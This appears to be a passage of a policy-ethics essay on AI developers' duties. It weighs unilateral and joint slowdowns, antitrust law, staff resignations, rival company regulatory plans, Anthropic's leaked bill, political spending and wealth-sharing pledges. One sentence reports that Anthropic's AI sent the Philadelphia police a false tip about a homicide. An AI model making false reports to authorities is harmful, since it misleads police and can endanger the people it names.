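Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe if both companies race. If one slows alone, the frontier might slow too, because the rival follows or because it had been relying on the first company's ideas. The chance of a catastrophe then falls to 8%. Alternatively, a less careful rival might take the lead and raise the chance to 13%. If *d* is the probability that slowing alone delays the frontier, the overall chance of a catastrophe, in percent, is:

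> 8*d* + 13(1 − *d*) = 13 − 5*d*

This is below 10% when *d* is more than 60%. If a company considers only the expected effect, it should slow if it is 70% confident of delaying the frontier, but not if it is 50% confident.

The result also depends on the rival being less careful. If the rival is equally careful, the risk stays at 10% when it takes the lead, and slowing alone can only help. Each developer therefore has a motive to think that its rivals are reckless. As Felstead notes, each may believe that it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going, but they can't all be right. A company's low opinion of its rivals should count for little unless people with no stake in the company agree.

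The length of the delay also matters. Suppose a developer is four months ahead. If it waits six weeks, it delays the frontier by six weeks and still leads by about two and a half months. If it waits six months, it delays the frontier by only four months and then falls behind. So a developer with a clear lead can slow down for a while without losing it. A developer that is behind can hardly delay the frontier by slowing down, except by taking some pressure off the leader.

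Two opposing considerations affect the estimate of *d*. Amodei accepts that "being ahead also accelerates the field", which suggests that a leader who slows would slow others too. Anthropic tries to stay ahead so that rivals will copy its safety practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) criticises this strategy, arguing that it also induces rivals to race towards more powerful AI. On the other side, Felstead quotes the Anthropic Institute's view that pausing alone would change who the front-runner is without producing the wider deliberation that the world lacks.

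Some critics think Anthropic should stop completely and use the publicity to warn people, a position its supporters call "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Williams and Freund partly support the second part of this, since they think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously and might have led others to act. Giving up billions of dollars is more convincing than publishing an essay. But a company can send this signal only once, and if governments ignore it, the company has less influence afterwards.

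Häggström does not think the decision should depend on such estimates. He considers it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world must unconditionally take any chance to delay or avoid doing so. This is plausible as a rule about one's own actions. If a factory's waste will probably poison a town, the owner can't justify dumping it by saying that a competitor would dump more. But the rule requires a company to stop only if its own work is likely to cause the disaster, and Amodei denies that Anthropic's work is. He thinks it is possible to build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

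That promise doesn't depend on what rivals do, so it is stronger in one respect than anything in the Responsible Scaling Policy. But it applies only if Anthropic decides that safe AI is impossible, not in the more likely case where Anthropic thinks safe AI is possible but believes it is building too fast to achieve it.

### Antitrust law

American law makes it risky for AI companies to agree to slow down together, even if that is much better than slowing alone. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they usually condemn agreements to limit output without considering the reasons. Felstead explains that a joint pause looks like such an agreement, because competitors would be agreeing not to develop or sell products.

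A court might not accept safety as a defence. Felstead describes a case in which an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Act. A court might be more sympathetic if the danger were a worldwide catastrophe, but a company's lawyers would still have to warn it about years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

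Companies can trust an agreement to pause more if it has firm commitments, notification, checks and penalties, but each of these is also evidence that competitors have made an illegal deal. Felstead discusses an intermediate design in which each company signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses. He thinks this would be easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still restrict another's output.

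Antitrust law does not prevent a company from slowing down on its own, since this involves no agreement. Anthropic needed nobody's permission for its November delay. A developer can therefore cite the law as an excuse for not signing a joint pause, but not for doing nothing. The legal obstacle to a joint pause also does not by itself justify a general exemption for the companies. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for one a ruse, and Felstead also wants any protection to be narrow enough that companies can't use it to hide ordinary collusion. Developers would not need an exemption if a law required them to stop at specified capability levels, because complying with a law isn't a conspiracy.

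### China

No American agreement would bind Chinese developers. Amodei argues that companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over those in authoritarian countries, chiefly China. If they slow down more than that, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to overtake them and create a serious risk to national security.

This argument limits how far the companies should slow down, but it isn't a reason to race. Suppose the American lead is nine months, or about 270 days, and the Chinese companies don't slow down at all. If the Americans delayed each new model by 14 days, they could release 19 models before losing their lead. With a 60-day delay they could release four, and with a 90-day delay, three. It is therefore hard to justify refusing a 14-day delay by pointing to China, but a permanent 90-day delay would require a larger lead or an agreement.

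Mowshowitz reports that Amodei himself thinks the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as controls on exports of advanced computer chips. These controls might lengthen the lead, but they could also make it harder to negotiate with the Chinese government.

Amodei has ranked the possible agreements by difficulty, according to ABC News. He thinks governments could most easily ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, and harder still to set a speed limit on models that improve themselves. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles while leaving each side with a deterrent. The comparison is optimistic, because inspectors can count missiles more easily than they can tell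 what a model is doing in a data centre.

### Which duty follows

What a developer must do depends on which of these assumptions is true:

| Situation | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Its own model would probably cause a catastrophe | Stop developing and using that model, whatever rivals do |
| It has a clear lead | Slow down by up to the length of its lead while the risk remains serious |
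| It is level with rivals that are equally careful | Slow down, since losing the lead would do no harm |
| It is level with a less careful rival that would probably follow | Slow down first, where the rival can see it |
| It is level with a less careful rival that would probably not follow | Keep its safeguards and work for a joint slowdown, but it need not slow down alone |
| It is well behind | Avoid adding to the pressure on the leader, and make its own models safe |

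The first row applies the duty not to cause harm. The others apply the capacity principle, with the connection condition already met, but the burden on the company could still limit what that principle requires. Someone who thinks the developer can be required to bear only a modest burden might accept a delay of six weeks in the second row but not one of six months.

A developer also has to decide which row it is in. The evidence from 2026 doesn't support choosing the fifth, though a developer will be tempted to, because it can then say that it wants to slow down but its rivals make this impossible. Rivals endorsed the general idea, at least one promised to match a specific step, and Anthropic's shares rose when it delayed a model. None of this shows that a long pause would work, but it gives a leading developer good reason to try a short one and see whether others follow. If they don't,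 it can resume training after a few weeks.

Anthropic's November measures are a reasonable first attempt, but they don't show that it has done its share. If Amodei thinks that every developer should wait at least 60 days and his own company waits 14, he needs to explain why its rivals' behaviour justifies the 46-day difference. The best answer would be a published estimate of how long Anthropic could wait before a less careful company overtook it. Outsiders could criticise that estimate, and without it we can't tell whether Anthropic has reached the limit of what it can safely do alone or has stopped at what is comfortable.

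### Whether staff should leave

The people who build the models have a similar choice. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Others think careful people should stay because less careful people may replace them if they leave, which is much the same reason Anthropic gives for staying in the race.

An employee's efficacy therefore depends on who would replace her. Suppose a safety researcher finds twelve serious flaws in her company's models every year, and her replacement would find nine. By staying, she catches three flaws a year that would otherwise go unnoticed. If her reputation also helps the company recruit people who make its models more powerful, staying might do more harm than good. An engineer who works on pretraining has a weaker case for staying, because his work directly speeds up development.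 But if the company can replace him in two months, his leaving won't slow it down much.

Leaving can also influence people outside the company. The chief executives' statements in September came just after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Berkowitz credits that resignation with bringing the safety debate to wide attention, though he says Amodei's essay wasn't necessarily a direct response to it. Later resignations would probably get less attention.

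Amodei unintentionally provides another argument for leaving. He asks people who join Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few people do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If employers care this much about why people refuse their offers, they probably also care about why people resign. An employee who leaves and explains which practice would have persuaded her to stay may have more influence than one who leaves quietly.

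Staff who remain have some power that outsiders lack. Under Anthropic's policy, at least 200 employees see the full versions of its risk reports, and staff can report breaches anonymously. The company also promises not to use contracts to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns publicly. These rules make it easier to object without resigning, if people use them.

The case for resigning also changes if employees act together. One resignation among the 1,171 people who signed the July statement would hardly affect the companies, but 300 in the same week might stop training for months. Employees who are willing to leave only with others could pledge to resign if enough others do, just as the clothing companies could make conditional pledges to their fund. Whether they should do so depends partly on where they work, because if they all left the most careful developer, a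 worse one might take the lead.

The answer therefore differs among people who work at these companies. A researcher whose replacement would be much worse has a good reason to stay, and an engineer who thinks his project is likely to cause a disaster has a duty to stop working on it. But neither may help hide a dangerous test result, and if they know a published safety report is false, they must tell someone who can correct it.

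## Must an AI developer seek new laws or share its wealth?

In June 2026 three AI developers published plans for how the US government should regulate them. OpenAI published its plan on 2 June, Anthropic on 10 June and Google later that month. A company that publishes such a plan more or less concedes that it should use its influence to get better laws. But the plans differ on what those laws should be, most of all on who could stop the release of a dangerous model.

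### What five companies ask for

In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes a government agency that could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models until it corrected a violation, and in extreme cases restrict models already in use. To prevent abuse, lawmakers could limit the agency to a list of specific violations or make it go to court for each remedy.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, test the most capable models before release. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

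Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests a regulator that the industry would fund and help run, under a federal agency with a veto. Before releasing a materially new model, a developer would attest that it had followed its own published safety framework.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compares these plans with the positions of Microsoft and Meta. In 2023, Microsoft proposed licences for powerful models and for the data centres that train them. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects review before release because he thinks even a month's delay could end the United States' lead.

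| Company | Who could stop a release | Who would check the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A government agency, perhaps only through a court | Independent evaluators, who would publish their reviews |
| OpenAI | Only the developer | CAISI before release, and an independent auditor every year |
| Google | Usually the developer, which would certify itself to the new regulator | Professional auditors every year, reporting in confidence |
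| Microsoft (2023) | A licensing body | Outside testers, as part of licensing |
| Meta | Only the developer | The government, through early access to partly trained models |

Google's and Anthropic's plans call for different kinds of audit. Under Google's plan, auditors would at first check only whether a developer had followed its own procedures. The developer could fix problems before the report was final, and the public would never see the report. In Google's summary, *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) calls the audits voluntary. Under Anthropic's plan, evaluators could publish their disagreements with the developer, and the government might assign them at random so that developers couldn't pick lenient ones.

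The companies also disagree about preemption, where a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. OpenAI wants Congress to preempt state laws on frontier safety once a comprehensive federal framework exists. In its framework, Anthropic accepts preemption only if the federal law is at least as strong as the strongest measures the company proposes, and asks courts to resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. Google wants the federal government to lead on national security, but Pielemeier and colleagues find no explicit position from the company on preemption.

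OpenAI wants government safety institutes in different countries to develop shared ways of measuring how far AI is automating its own development. Amodei proposes a coalition of democracies that would share advanced chips with one another, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. Google hopes other governments will automatically accept any model that its proposed American regulator has verified. That would save the companies a lot of repeated testing, but it would also give a board that includes industry representatives influence over which models people in other countries can use. Meta's statement deals only with cooperation between American developers and their own government.

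### Anthropic's confidential bill

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case to a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. The bill would also preempt state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

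Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, considers Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress introduced in July. Under the draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how blocking it might harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim thinks the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on security, containment failures and automated AI research.

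Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied to the critics, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the framework as a bill, that the damage thresholds came from California law, and that the power to halt a model needs safeguards against abuse. He promised to rewrite the preemption wording.

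His worry about abuse is reasonable, but Anthropic's own June framework had a better answer, which was to let the agency impose a temporary block in an emergency that would lapse unless a court upheld it. Mowshowitz wants much the same thing, a formal way to take a model down and argue about it in court soon afterwards.

### Facts, values or interests?

If the companies disagree because they have different evidence, more evidence should bring them closer. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes his own position changing in this way. In 2025 Anthropic supported laws that required only transparency, because nobody yet knew which safety tests would matter. Now that the risks are clearer, he wants binding rules like those for aircraft, and he thinks AI may later need stricter ones, like those for nuclear materials. A good estimate of the American lead would also help settle Zuckerberg's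 claim about a month's delay.

But OpenAI and Anthropic published their plans within days of each other and listed almost the same dangers, and only Anthropic wanted a government power to block models. They might disagree about how competent an agency would be. They might also weigh mistakes differently. Suppose a model has probability *p* of being dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model does harm *D*, and blocking a safe one loses benefits worth *B*. Blocking has the better expected result when:

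> *pD* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which means *p* > *B* / (*B* + *D*)

Someone who thinks *D* is 99 times as bad as *B* would block any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous. Someone who thinks it is nine times as bad would block a model only if the chance were above 10%. If both estimate a 5% chance from the same test results, the first would block the model and the second would allow it.

The remaining explanation is self-interest. Hashim attributes the October draft to a company protecting itself after the executive branch had targeted it. A company can have that motive and still be right that officials abuse their powers. But fear of abuse explains only part of the draft, because it is a good reason to involve a court but no reason to let evaluators certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research organisation LawAI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least bothersome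 audits at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of the same problem in June.

These explanations have different implications for the capacity principle. If two companies honestly weigh mistakes differently, the principle gives them no common target, just as it gave none to the clothing company and the trade union federation. But a company that asks for a weak law because it is cheaper is making an excuse, and its duty is no less definite.

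The plans also overlap. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all support published safety frameworks, incident reporting and some kind of outside audit, so none of them can cite moral disagreement as a reason not to back those measures. They have a real duty to do so, though perhaps one that requires little change from them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules, finds that the state bills that became law mostly mirrored industry practice, while the most demanding ones failed.

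A bill that contains popular measures can still be harmful overall. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good because it would preempt state laws. So a developer can't meet its duty by supporting just any AI safety bill.

### What the political money bought

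Companies and their executives also try to influence who writes the laws. Much of their political spending goes through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on American elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats in the 2026 elections.

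The largest network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its biggest donors. A rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. Meta funds its own super PACs in Texas and California, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

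Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First Action, a nonprofit in the second network. According to WYSU (2026), the company said it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while vast resources went to opponents of regulation. A spokesman for the group has said the gift can pay for educating the public about AI policy but not for election campaigns. By late June, however, supporters of regulation had spent more on elections than opponents had, nearly $28 million compared with $22 million, according to Fortune (2026).

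The two networks fought hardest over a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. In the general election, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

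Crypto companies spent even more and did no better. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the side crypto and AI super PACs supported had lost nine of the twelve competitive races with a result by the morning after the election. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Altman may be right, but lost elections don't prove it, since the same candidates might have lost by more without the money. Spending can also work by frightening politicians who never become targets. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, thinks crypto super PACs get much of their leverage in Congress this way, and that their losses have weakened it. A state legislator who saw Bores lose might still hesitate to sponsor an AI law, and election results wouldn't show that effect.

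A developer with a duty to seek better laws therefore has little reason to think it must pay for elections, since the money has no clear benefit and voters may resent it. If the two networks mostly cancel each other out, their donors could save tens of millions of dollars by agreeing to stop together. Anthropic could offer to give nothing in 2028 if Leading the Future's main donors did the same. Federal filings would show whether the super PACs had kept to the deal, but nonprofits such as Public First Action don't have to name their donors, so the donors would also have to promise to disclose gifts to these groups.

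### What the government can do to a developer

The government has more direct power over the companies than they have over it. On 12 June, two days after Anthropic proposed giving the federal government power to block models, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until 1 July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) adds that OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although a presidential order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

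Anthropic is also in a dispute with the Pentagon. It wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September, according to The Next Web, a federal appeals court upheld the designation 2–1, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

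These cases make it hard to argue that developers are now more powerful than the state. They also give developers a better reason than public relations to seek legislation. Mowshowitz calls the June withdrawal a terrible, ad hoc use of a power that the government does need, and thinks it damaged relations with American allies. A law could set out the grounds for blocking a model, apply them to every developer and provide a quick appeal. Amodei argues that neither companies nor governments can safely have full control of AI, and that both need checks.

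The Pentagon case also shows the difference between refusing to take part and deciding for everyone else. A company that won't supply a model for mass surveillance is limiting only its own conduct, which takes much less authority than drafting the surveillance law. The government can look for another supplier. But if every capable supplier refused, they would in effect be setting military policy together, and Congress would have a stronger claim to decide.

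### Are the companies writing their own rules?

Critics think that AI companies are doing the government's job. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety protocols. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, report that President Trump has endorsed a voluntary framework under which the companies regulate themselves and possibly each other. They compare the companies' power to that of the robber barons, the industrialists who dominated the American economy in the late nineteenth century.

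A company can shape the rules even if it doesn't get everything it asks for, because others argue over its draft. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) finds that OpenAI's plan specifies preemption far more fully than the risk measurements, thresholds and assessors that the rest of the plan depends on. If Congress enacted the more developed parts first, it would override state laws before anything replaced them. A critic in Tech Policy Press argues that Google is helping to define what counts as an AI problem by separating frontier dangers from everyday uses of AI.

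The companies reply that they are asking for oversight. OpenAI says in its plan that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, and that no single company should decide the pace of AI development. Google points to existing regulators that industries fund and governments supervise, including those for stockbrokers and electricity networks. The companies also know more than Congress does about how to test their models.

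AI developers' expertise is a good reason to consult them, and Congress can reject whatever they send, but these points defend open advice much better than a confidential bill. If only one company's lawyers have drafted the details, busy legislators may adopt the lawyers' choices without noticing them. After the White House learned that Anthropic's AI had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide, it announced that reporting such incidents was "not optional". This suggests that officials can insist on a rule when they want one, even under a voluntary framework.

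### Three ways to share the wealth

In October 2026, shortly before selling shares to the public, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a new public benefit fund. VandeHei and Allen calculate that this would be worth $100 billion if the company were worth $2 trillion. With earlier pledges by founders and employees, about 20% of its shares are now meant for the public good. Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public instead, and promised every American child one share of his company SpaceX. At current prices, those shares would cost $10.5 billion, or about $150 for each of roughly 70 million children. Altman has suggested that the US government own 5% of OpenAI through a fund that could pay the returns to citizens, as Alaska does with its oil money. This would probably need approval from Congress.

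The plans are easier to compare if they all start with the same gift. Suppose each company gives away $100 billion of shares, or 5% of a $2 trillion company, and the shares earn 4% a year:

| Who receives the shares | Who controls the $100 billion | What people get |
|---|---|---|
| A fund whose managers the company chooses | The managers | Up to $4 billion of grants a year |
| The government | Congress and the president | About $12 a year for each of 340 million Americans, if Congress pays it all out |
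| Children | 70 million children and their parents | About $1,430 of shares each, earning $57 a year |

The fund could do the most for any one problem, and it could help people outside the United States, who get nothing from the other two plans. But people who owe their position to the company would choose the problem. If the Treasury held the stake, voters would have some control through Congress, but the government would have a reason not to regulate the company. A safety rule that reduced the company's value by 10% would cost the Treasury $10 billion. The children's plan gives citizens the most freedom with the money but hardly any influence over AI, since each child would have less than a billionth of the votes.

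None of the plans changes who runs the company. Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, but Fortune reported in October 2026 that the company's share structure lets them do so without losing control. Through a jointly owned company, they hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything except the election of most of the board. A separate trust elects those directors, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. The founders' control ends only once the number of founders in the joint company has been below three for 90 days.

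Suppose the founders together owned 10% of the shares and gave away 80% of their stake. They would then own 2% of the shares but still cast just over half the votes. If the other votes followed share ownership, a public fund with 5% of the shares would have about 2.5% of the votes. One could defend this arrangement because it lets the founders put safety ahead of profit when other shareholders object, but the public would still have to trust the founders, however much stock they gave away.

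The capacity principle doesn't determine how much anyone must give. A founder with $20 billion who gives away 80% still has $4 billion, so most people would call the burden modest. But a company that gives away shares reduces what its other shareholders own, which is Friedman's objection to managers who are generous with other people's money. Anthropic partly avoided this by making its 5% pledge before the public sale, so new investors could take it into account. The timing makes the pledge easier to justify to investors, but it doesn't show that 5% is enough.

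### Is distribution the developer's job?

Rawls would question whether a company should decide this. He held that his principles of justice apply to the basic structure of society, meaning its main political, legal and economic institutions, and not directly to the choices that people and firms make within it. One reason is that no firm can foresee how millions of separate transactions will affect the distribution of wealth. Taxes and public services can correct the overall result, and firms can then pursue their own aims within known rules. On this view, an AI developer should pay its taxes, and Congress should decide how much of the developer's wealth the public gets.

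The philosopher G. A. Cohen rejected this division of labour in *Where the Action Is* (1997). He asked why, if inequality is acceptable only when it helps the worst off, talented people may demand high pay for work they could do just as happily for less. In his view, a just society needs both good laws and people who care about equality in their own choices. Cohen would ask a similar question of founders who say that AI wealth belongs to everyone but keep tens of billions of dollars of it.

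Murphy goes further in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998). He argues that the same basic principles apply to institutions and people, and treats institutions as tools for fulfilling duties that people already have. On this view, a company should compare giving money away with changing the law and do whichever helps more. If it has $1 billion to spend, and a new tax would raise $200 billion over ten years, a campaign for the tax has the higher expected value if it raises the tax's chance of passing by more than half a percentage point. This assumes that Congress would do as much good with each dollar as the company would.

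Technology might also be part of the basic structure. Iason Gabriel argues in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI systems increasingly shape how major institutions work, so principles of justice apply to how people design and use them. If he is right, a developer whose models are used in deciding who gets a loan or a job can't leave justice to the tax authorities.

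The division of labour remains a good argument against requiring a company to give away an exact percentage, because the company would be privately deciding a question that belongs to the public. But it doesn't excuse the company from politics, since Rawls also thinks people must help to establish just institutions. The argument also works only if others set the rules, so a company that spends millions of dollars on shaping the tax code can't claim that paying the resulting tax is all it owes.

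For wealth, this favours supporting a tax. Amodei suggests that taxes on relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax could pay for long-term income support if AI permanently destroys many jobs. An extra 10% tax on a company's annual profits of $40 billion would raise $4 billion, the same as the income from the imaginary fund. If the tax also applied to four rivals with the same profits, it would raise $20 billion a year, and none of the five could gain an advantage by giving less.

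### Testing the bill and the pledge

The five legitimacy tests give different results for Anthropic's draft bill and its pledge of shares:

| Test | The October draft bill | The 5% pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Fails, since the draft stayed confidential until it leaked | Passes on the amount, but the company must also publish the fund's rules and who runs it |
| Openness to challenge | Passes only in part, since most critics could object only because of the leak | Passes if people outside the company can overrule or remove the managers |
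| Reversibility | Weak, since Congress could repeal it but states and regulators could not strengthen it | Passes, since a later government could still tax the company |
| Consistency | Fails, since it asks for less than the public framework did | Passes if the company's lobbyists support the taxes that Amodei suggests |
| Self-application | Passes if it costs rivals about as much as it costs Anthropic | Passes, since it binds only Anthropic |

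Anthropic could easily have avoided the bill's failures. It had already published its framework, so it could have published the draft too, with its reasons for each difference between the two. The pledge does better than the bill, mainly because it imposes nothing on anyone else. Its weakness is that the company controls the fund, but the company could give up that control by letting outsiders appoint and dismiss the fund's managers.

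An AI developer has a duty to seek new laws, but only part of that duty is definite. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google must each publicly support the measures they say are necessary, and may not privately lobby for weaker ones or pay others to do so. They must publish any bill they draft when they send it to Congress. The principle does not determine how likely a catastrophe must be before the government may block a model, and people who own no shares in the company should decide that.

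A developer's duties to share its wealth are even less definite. No developer has a duty to give away a specific percentage of its shares, such as 5%, or to choose a fund over a government stake. But a company that says AI's benefits belong to everyone must not oppose the taxes that would share them, and if it calls a donation a public fund, it must let the public overrule the fund's managers.

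## What can be required meanwhile, and how to check it

A company can be honestly unsure whether it must campaign for a law, delay a model or give away its shares, either because it lacks the facts or because informed people disagree about the values involved. It can usually do something useful before anyone settles the question. Even while unsure, it might have five duties: to investigate, to disclose what only it knows, not to obstruct other people's reforms, to signal willingness to cooperate, and to build the ability to act later.

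These duties are less demanding than the larger duty, so they need less justification, but most of them still depend on the agent having some connection to the problem. The foreign insurer in the clothing case can't investigate every labour ministry in the world, but it can avoid lobbying any of them against inspections.

### Investigating

The $50 million campaign described earlier had a net expected gain of $250 million if it went to plan and a net expected loss of $150 million if it caused a backlash. Suppose the chance of a backlash is 70%. The campaign's expected value, in millions of dollars, is then:

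> 0.3 × 250 − 0.7 × 150 = −30

The company has no duty to run a campaign that will probably do more harm than good. But suppose research could reveal in advance whether there would be a backlash. The company would campaign if there wasn't going to be one, and otherwise stay out:

> 0.3 × 250 + 0.7 × 0 = 75

Without the research, the company's best option is to stay out, which is worth $0, so the research is worth up to $75 million. If the company could find out by testing its advertisements in two districts for $2 million, it may have a duty to run the test even though it has no duty to campaign.

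Real research is less reliable. If the test gives the right answer 80% of the time, it is worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 250 − 0.7 × 0.2 × 150, or $39 million. At 60% it is worth $3 million. A test that is right only 55% of the time is worth nothing, because the company should stay out whatever the result.

These sums measure the benefit to society, so a company required to bear only modest costs might still be excused from a very expensive study. Research is also pointless if it couldn't change the decision, such as another injury survey when the dispute is about values.

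The calculation also covers only outcomes that somebody has thought of. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, examined the safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that none committed to a process for discovering new kinds of risk. Companies also neglect some risks they know about. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card from a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, none of nine leading developers had run a controlled trial of how much its flagship model helps people cause harm.

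### Disclosing what only the agent knows

The clothing company's buyers visit the dye mill and see the burns. If nobody else does, the company has information the ministry needs, and it can hand it over without deciding which reform is best.

This duty depends on someone else being able to use the information, and it doesn't require publication that would hurt people. If the mill would sack any dyer who complained, the company should give the names only to an inspector, in confidence. AI companies can argue that describing how they protect their models would help thieves. That justifies withholding some details, but not all of them, since some companies have published some of their protections.

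Voluntary disclosure can also penalise honest developers. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished testing only after a period of broad internal use. No other developer explained how its outside tests related to internal use, so OpenAI drew a criticism that others may deserve too. A rule that covers every developer avoids this problem. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident and New York gives them 72 hours, and both shorten this to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI told the institute that it had no written requirement of its own to notify any outside body.

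The trend in voluntary disclosure is discouraging. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that developers became less transparent about their most general models in 2025, after improving the year before.

### Leaving other people's reforms alone

An agent that does nothing to bring about a reform can at least avoid blocking it. This requires little, and it applies even to an agent with no connection to the problem. But it assumes the reform is worthwhile. A company that sincerely thinks a bill would do harm may oppose it openly, so a duty never to oppose reform would be too broad.

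A narrower duty is easier to defend. An agent may not lobby against measures it says are necessary, deceive people about a proposal, or silence those who have evidence for it. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute marked Meta down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops people from criticising the company and can obstruct reform without any lobbying.

A company's opposition to a bill is harder to judge when the bill combines several measures. In 2024, OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required outside evaluations and incident reports, and it now supports both. The company may have changed its mind, or it may have objected to other parts of the bill. Its opposition therefore isn't enough to show a breach, although a private campaign against outside evaluations today would be.

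### Signalling willingness to cooperate

In *Unethical Consumption & Obligations to Signal*, Lawford-Smith considers shoppers who buy goods made in sweatshops. One shopper's boycott will probably change nothing, and each may stay passive because she thinks nobody else would join her. Lawford-Smith argues that a shopper must at least avoid giving others a reason to think nobody would join them. She should signal that she will act if enough others will, as a step towards forming a group that can act. This duty rests only on the capacity to help, so it is close to the capacity principle.

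A signal has to be credible. Lawford-Smith imagines someone wearing a T-shirt with an offer to offset her emissions if other people do the same. The offer is less credible if activists round the corner are giving the T-shirts away. Lawford-Smith concludes that the best signal is often to buy ethically made goods in public, which costs something.

This seems to conflict with her view that a boycott is often too much to ask of someone as a way of avoiding harm. She answers that whether a burden is too much to ask depends on the good at stake. Not buying one shirt achieves almost nothing, but the signal it sends might help to create a group that could change an industry. People who think everyone has a fixed budget of time and money for doing good will reject this answer, since the boycott uses the same amount of that budget whatever its purpose.

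Lawford-Smith also expects signals to spread exponentially, which is optimistic. If each signal prompts an average of 0.5 more, one shopper starts a chain that averages only two signals, including her own. If each prompts an average of 0.9 more, the chain averages ten. It keeps growing only if that average is above one.

An AI developer has only a few rivals, and they watch it closely, so its signals are much more likely to be noticed than a shopper's. But by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind had given up almost nothing by calling for a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that no company had offered to move first or defined what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide. Anthropic's six-week delay in November was a better signal because the company gave something up.

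Signalling fails when something other than despair holds the others back. They will ignore the signal if they don't want to cooperate, and they may suspect a trick if the agent would profit from their restraint.

### Building the ability to act later

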